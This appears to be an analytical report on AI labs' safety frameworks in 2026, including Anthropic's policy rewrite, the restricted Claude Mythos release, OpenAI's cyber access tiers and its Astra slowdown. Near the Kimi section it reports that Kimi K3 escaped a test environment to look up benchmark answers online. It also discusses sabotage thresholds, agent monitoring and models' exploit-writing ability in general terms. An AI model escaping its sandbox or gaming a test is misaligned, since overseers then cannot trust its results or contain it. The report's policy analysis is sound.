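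The commitment still affected what Anthropic built. Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal account of the change, he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's researchers gave priority to filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required something like them. Other departments then had to run the filters cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to use the filters. Karnofsky doubts that this would have happened without the policy, although he isn't sure it was worth the effort. He was arguing for the rewrite, so his praise for the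 old version is fairly credible.

### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision up to July 2026. The last column of the table is a judgement about what Anthropic was obliged to do afterwards.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research and reports on capabilities and safeguards; tests replication less strictly; replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold | Mixed |
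| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports, a Roadmap and external review | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
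| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets fewer staff see full Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

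In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped several rules that outsiders could have checked and substituted rules that depend on its own judgement. For example, it had promised to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold, but now it had to give only "informal estimates" of how further development would affect a model. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed one group of its tests to establish the buffer, and said that current techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic was dropping a rule it had not fully kept, as OpenAI did with its promise to test fine-tuned models, but Anthropic was more open about the lapse than OpenAI.

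The 2.2 revision came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic justified excluding more insiders by arguing that its main fear about biological weapons was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

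This argument is coherent, although a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that covering them would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Anthropic therefore appears to have narrowed the requirement partly because it could not have met the broader one in time, which makes the timing look worse. No evidence connects this deadline to a rival's release.

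### How version 3.0 works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It lists both for each of four capability thresholds, and the two lists differ more at the more dangerous thresholds.

The lowest threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects will also meet its recommendation for the industry. The next threshold concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic promises protections of similar strength over a wider range of uses, but its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. That recommendation would probably require roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation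 RAND's scale, which means protecting a model's weights from state-level attackers.

The third threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, particularly inside AI companies. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen, while it promises to describe its own models' abilities and its monitoring. The fourth concerns models that can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks developers of these models should be able to withstand the most capable states and even their own chief executives. It plans security research, detailed logging, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

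Three new mechanisms are supposed to keep the company working on safety without the threat of a pause.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals with dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try to avoid making them easier simply because it can't achieve them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Karnofsky thinks achievable goals motivate staff better than abstract ideals do. Reaching this goal early is consistent with that, but it could also mean the goal was too easy.

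Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it assesses the combined risk from all the company's public models and any internal models that add significant risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high but proceeds partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

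External review is the weakest of the three. It is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the fourth threshold) and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic then gets a nearly complete copy and publishes an assessment. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and says it doesn't partly because his team ran short of time. Anthropic was already running trial reviews when it published the policy.

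### What Anthropic removed

The main loss was the pause commitment. Anthropic also removed or weakened several requirements that would have told outsiders when to expect a delay:

- It no longer sets out rising levels of safeguards that it must itself reach. Protection against theft by states, which belonged to the future ASL-4 standard, is now only a recommendation to the industry.
- It abolished the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which a model would have crossed once it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing aims of their own.
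- It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to hacking. Hacking had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had said it was studying it. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these omissions.

The second item may have had the earliest effect. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". That day it published a report on the risk of sabotage from such models, as it had promised, but it later replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

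Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. The rewrite loosened only the requirements for more capable models, by softening the obligation and, for AI research, also raising the threshold at which it applies.

### The appendix on competitors

In Appendix A Anthropic says when its rivals' behaviour creates extra duties.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
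| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
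| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, because neither of the first two duties applies when it isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful.

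Under the first row, a rival's surprise release can also directly affect Anthropic's obligations. If Anthropic were holding back a model and another lab suddenly released an equally capable one, Anthropic would no longer have a significant lead, and its duty to delay would end. It could then release the model quickly without breaking or rewriting any rule. OpenAI's competitor clause starts from the company's normal safeguards and lets it lower them after publicly acknowledging the change, whereas Anthropic starts with weaker obligations and strengthens them when its rivals are careful or far behind.

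Karnofsky thinks the appendix's benefits and drawbacks are both "pretty low". He argues that labs know little about one another's safeguards and even less about rivals' unreleased models, so a stricter promise to pause unless rivals had proved their caution could commit Anthropic to a burdensome pause that nobody thought wise. This objection is fair, but the same lack of information makes it unlikely that Anthropic will ever have the strong evidence needed to trigger the duties it did accept.

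The three situations and their duties are the same in version 3.4 as in 3.0. In April Anthropic clarified that the appendix does not stop it from pausing in other circumstances. In the version 3.4 text, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The addition created no duty, since Anthropic says this was already true under 3.0 and a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

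A change in the definition of "highly capable" has more practical effect, because the first two duties depend on it. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave two ways to qualify. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of AI. In the policy's example, available computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two successive ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

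To decide whether a model counted as highly capable, Version 3.1 compared the speed of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Since July, progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models. If human researchers found fewer new ideas and AI exactly made up the difference, progress would stay level and the model would not count as highly capable. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which level progress is not. The reasoning is sound, but the revision makes both external review and the duties in Appendix A harder to trigger.

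### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, Washington was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. RAND calls its own top level of security "currently not possible".

The evidence of risk was most ambiguous in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it had no proof that the risk was high. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the precaution had been necessary. A lab that paused development in this position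 would have trouble persuading rivals or governments to follow.

The argument about competition best explains why Anthropic gave up the pause itself. Anthropic wrote that if a careful lab stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to TIME when he spoke of rivals "blazing ahead". The argument also suits a company that makes its money by selling frontier models. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other labs safer, and the announcement offers only a little. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that its ideas helped inform laws such as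 California's.

Karnofsky also argues that the pause commitment made honest risk assessment harder. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required security that Karnofsky thinks the company could not have built in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would therefore have done the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Under version 3.0, staff can report a high risk without automatically stopping the company.

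Any strict rule that a lab enforces on itself has this problem, and OpenAI faced something like it when researchers rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness after the launch. But the pressure came from the serious consequences of crossing the threshold, and Anthropic removed it by removing those consequences. The company could instead have kept them and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although Karnofsky says suitable outsiders were hard to find even for reviewing reports.

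### Whether one release triggered the rewrite

Several rivals released models in the weeks before 24 February, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the 5th and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 19th. Anthropic could not have written a new policy in response to either, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and calls the process "very long and effortful". The archive of Roadmap goals shows that Anthropic had set its goal on finding jailbreaks by 19 February, the day Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

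DeepSeek's earlier release of R1, on 20 January 2025, is harder to rule out as an influence, because Karnofsky started his campaign within six weeks of it. He doesn't mention DeepSeek, but he writes that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier", which he declines to name, would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. He attributes the timing to having joined Anthropic full-time in January to work on the policy. He also says he never thought that responsible labs should slow down alone while others refused to. R1 may have strengthened that opinion, but there is no evidence that it did.

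The best evidence against a single trigger is in the policy itself. Anthropic describes a careful lab pausing while careless ones press on, and says "this situation has not yet arisen". It was preparing for competition it expected to face later, which fits steady competitive pressure much better than a release shock. Anthropic's statement about competition is also better evidence than anything available for the disputed launches of 2025 and 2026.

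Karnofsky would give more weight to learning, since he writes that the revision is "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. The ambiguous biology results are specific evidence that makes this claim believable. But those results can't have prompted his first proposals, because Anthropic spent most of the year after them gathering the results. The flaw that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment was that a lab pausing alone would fall behind. Learning explains the Risk Reports and the achievable goals quite well, but without competition Anthropic would have had little reason to give up the pause.

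### Whether the promise had been binding

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about what Anthropic had promised. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments. In his view, the policy's purpose was never to have Anthropic pause alone.

Many people outside Anthropic had understood it differently. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company, as Odysseus was bound to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the commitment, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

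Long before the rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critical post, called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause, and predicted that Anthropic would not pause in practice. The policy's text supports this criticism, at least after Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. But when a company lets people believe it has made a firm promise, it gains their trust and some of their labour because of that belief, and pointing to an old footnote does not give those back.

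Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but ended up mildly in favour. They thought that if Anthropic reached a threshold without the required safeguards, it could either pause and fall behind or invoke its exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it was better to drop the commitment in advance and explain why. They worried most that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they had already thought it unlikely to pause. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports.

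*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a much harsher commentary, objects that Anthropic will no longer withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first", and questions why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The old policy already allowed something similar, but only as an exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits justify the risks, but it is required to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are all careful.

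Openly changing a policy is certainly better than quietly breaching it, as xAI did with its own limit on dishonesty. Staff, customers and legislators can read the new policy and stop relying on the old one. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use the exception in it, and concedes that this would not have been "obviously" wrong. But he feared that a last-minute reversal would teach other labs to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

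### A delay without a promise

In November 2026, despite having removed its pause commitment, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

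The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can hold back without a pause commitment, but it is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared the old policy might require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry must slow down. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate.

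Outside pressure may have contributed to the delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) writes that the delay came as the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors do not seem to have feared that six weeks would let rivals get ahead.

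## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and how rivals responded, 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. A rival's strong model normally gives other labs a reason to hurry, but this release also gave them an example of restraint they could follow.

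### What Mythos could do

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and an exploit is an attack that uses a flaw. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and in many cases turned them into working exploits with little human guidance. It could reliably write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Claude Opus 4.6 had done only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had left out some of the browser's defences for the test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They were most concerned that it could also build complete attacks from start to finish.

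Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound formidable, so outside tests are important. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits.

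### A restriction that no policy required

Anthropic made Claude Mythos available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to its programme page, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but didn't block suspicious hacking requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It planned to block many such requests in any similarly capable model it released to the public.

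Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos to give defenders a head start. The company predicted in its launch post that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison thought the restriction was necessary.

Anthropic said its decision to restrict the release of Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company was more careful than it had promised to be. That is to its credit, but it is weak evidence of whether written commitments hold under pressure, because no rule required Anthropic to withhold the model or would have stopped it from changing its mind.

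Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, the day the company published its rewritten policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, and the old policy had no hacking threshold either, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic changed the policy to suit Mythos. The model may well have crossed the old policy's lower threshold for AI research, which the rewrite abolished. Anthropic still published an assessment of the risk from misalignment, which it judged very low but higher than for earlier models.

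The record on testing is mixed. Before giving staff wide access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking, for the first time, whether a model might damage its internal systems. METR, Epoch AI and other outsiders tested the model before the announcement. Yet in outside tests of its ability to do AI research, the model was "severely time constrained" and could run only a limited number of experiments, even though no public launch was approaching. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to meet a publication requirement in its new policy.

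### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Customers who proved their identity, for example with a photo of a government ID, got fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive. Willison (2026) wrote that it appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 itself as High in hacking capability, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

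OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 in late April and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the company's three levels of access with a request for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a harmless alternative. For vetted defenders, it writes the exploit but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber does both for customers who have passed stricter checks.

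Anthropic withheld the hacking ability itself, whereas OpenAI sold it to everyone and restricted how freely they could use it. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that UK AISI had also tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step network attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos, and did slightly better than Mythos on individual expert-level tasks. So within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, anyone could use a model about as good at hacking as Mythos, with only OpenAI's safeguards to keep attackers from using that ability.

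| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| Who could use it | More than 50 selected organisations | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Conditions | Cybersecurity work only, with monitoring | Strict identity checks, approved uses, monitoring |
| Similar ability on general sale | No | Yes, in GPT-5.5, with more refusals |
| Framework level for hacking | None, because the policy has no such threshold | None stated in the announcement |
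| Published testing | Detailed system card and UK AISI's results | Announcement says it isn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5; findings from early use to follow |

OpenAI therefore did more to widen access than to copy Anthropic's restrictions. The company argued in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced hacking abilities "should reach defenders broadly", with more access for those it had more reason to trust. This position was reasonable, and it was also good marketing, since Anthropic had left most of the world's defenders without Mythos.

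Mythos probably affected the timing or publicity of OpenAI's April announcement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI might simply have envied Anthropic, but said that a safer way to release dangerous models was emerging from the two programmes. OpenAI's announcements contain no sign that it brought GPT-5.5 forward or cut its testing. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 nearly ready when Anthropic announced Mythos, so the announcement probably didn't surprise it much, even if it surprised everyone else.

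Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos may have slightly reduced the business OpenAI lost by limiting GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted customers, since other customers could not buy an unrestricted Mythos instead. But OpenAI had chosen to vet customers before it could have known what Anthropic would do.

Google responded by joining the release as a launch partner. It also sells access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service, Vertex AI, which gave it a commercial interest in a rival's restricted release. Google DeepMind added its lower tier of thresholds the same month, but no available evidence connects that change with Mythos.

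### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the US government

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to the system card for both, Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to everyone. When a customer asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called this "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that it would also affect some legitimate work. This was roughly what Anthropic had said in April it would do.

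On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, DW reported. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline altogether. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

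The department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

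By then OpenAI was in a similar position. Axios reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The US government had never made such a request before a launch. OpenAI began the release the next day with about 20 companies. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. The government cleared a broad launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

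The Information pointed out that OpenAI's limited preview resembled Anthropic's in April, but only Anthropic's appears to have been the lab's own idea. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, and President Trump's executive order that month asked only for a framework under which labs could choose to give the government early access. But the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to limit its own release.

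OpenAI also said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Altman told staff that complying was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. These statements, and the launch two days after clearance, suggest that OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 to the public in June if the government had let it. If so, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cause the delay.

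Anthropic's conduct after June is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Fable 5 came back with better protections, that might be because of the company's bargain with the Commerce Department rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The government's action also spoiled what could have been a test of OpenAI's commitments. Anthropic's best models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, which gave OpenAI an excellent opportunity to take Anthropic's customers by launching early. But OpenAI needed the government's goodwill too, so its patience is weak evidence of how firmly it would have kept its own commitments. Better evidence comes from April and May, before the government stepped in, and from later decisions that the labs justified by citing their own rules, such as OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra.

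### Commercial reasons for holding back

Restricting a model can also be good business. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable at all and then fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. It finds Anthropic's behaviour understandable on economic grounds, and thinks the company's safety arguments make it unusual. The question is a little unfair, because Fable 5 passes dangerous requests to a weaker model. But Anthropic wanted to sell its best model to the public, and did so nine weeks after withholding the first Mythos.

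Several features of the two releases served Anthropic's interests. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to some of the world's largest companies, which could pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) By limiting the release, Anthropic also told everyone else that it had a model too powerful for general sale. Fable 5 passes some requests related to distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers, to the weaker model. Blocking distillation may slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors.

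A more cynical theory is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely in April and had enough by June. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this among several explanations but gives no inside evidence for it. The terms of access don't fit the theory well, because a company that was only short of computing power could have charged more or limited each customer's use, and wouldn't have needed to confine its partners to cybersecurity. Still, a shortage would have made the decision to restrict access easier, since Anthropic couldn't have served the customers it was turning away.

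This weakens the restriction as a precedent, because a lab that gains less from holding back a model may not follow Anthropic's example, but it doesn't make the restriction insincere.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI could not have followed that example without changing its business. It publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so it can't vet or monitor users, or withdraw a model after release. To limit misuse, it has to make the model itself less capable.

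Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, it had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed both but kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, providing the source code and a short hint and allowing three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained with the security material and tasks succeeded on 90.5% of the tests, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

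The failure rate doubled, so the reduction in hacking ability is real, but the released model is still very good at hacking. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Government testers quoted by TechInformed said even K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in. The new figures come from Moonshot's own test, so they are more useful for comparing the two versions than for judging how dangerous either is.

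Moonshot's cuts also removed little that most customers pay for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The cuts did leave the model behind DeepSeek's competing open model on Moonshot's hacking test, where the DeepSeek model scored 85.7%. If the programming result holds up, other labs that publish weights could make similar cuts without ruining their models for programmers, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decides.

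The reports don't link Moonshot's decision to Mythos, and the company had other reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes the cuts in the context of wider fears that AI would greatly boost hacking.

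The head start Anthropic could have given defenders also depends on how quickly open models catch up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, cites UK AISI's finding that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the gap of six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. If the newer gap also applies to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. GPT-5.5 had caught up much sooner, but OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban customers, which nobody can do when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

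Moonshot did not want open models to push the limits of AI hacking, and it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by arguing that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Mythos Preview was never public, so by keeping it restricted, Anthropic avoided raising the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considered acceptable. But if a closed lab publicly released a model that was much better at hacking, Moonshot could use the same reasoning to justify releasing a nearly equal open model three months later.

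## OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August and September 2026

Anthropic held back Mythos although no written rule required it to. Four months later, a written rule did apply when OpenAI slowed its next big model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. It released the model on 3 September, after pausing some training and adding safeguards. This is the best example so far of a capability threshold delaying a lab while its rivals kept going, although the threshold was only one cause of the slowdown.

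### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI made its first decision quickly. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests had shown large advances in programming and hacking. After also hearing from experts, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It told the public the next day.

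| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's duty under its framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Add safeguards during the development of any model forecast to reach Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements; began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent |
| 18 August | The same | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold; announced a rewrite of the framework |
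| 28 August | The same | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | At Critical, halt development until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Release only with sufficient safeguards | Released Astra to selected organisations |

The duty to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical. On 7 August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached that level, so on a literal reading it had to add safeguards but not halt development. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards good enough. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra as Critical while admitting that it lacked the necessary safeguards.

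OpenAI had good reason to take a few weeks to decide the rating, because it was still gathering evidence. But it has no deadline for making such decisions. A lab could leave a rating open and continue some development while it builds its safeguards, then confirm the rating once a halt would no longer set it back.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell when the condition for ending a halt has been met. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written a Critical standard. In its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to stop malicious people from using a model like Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI set no threshold for meeting either.

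### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. All 20 had been disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and wrote much less text. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

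Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. For the browser, it built a complete attack that took control of the computer when somebody opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

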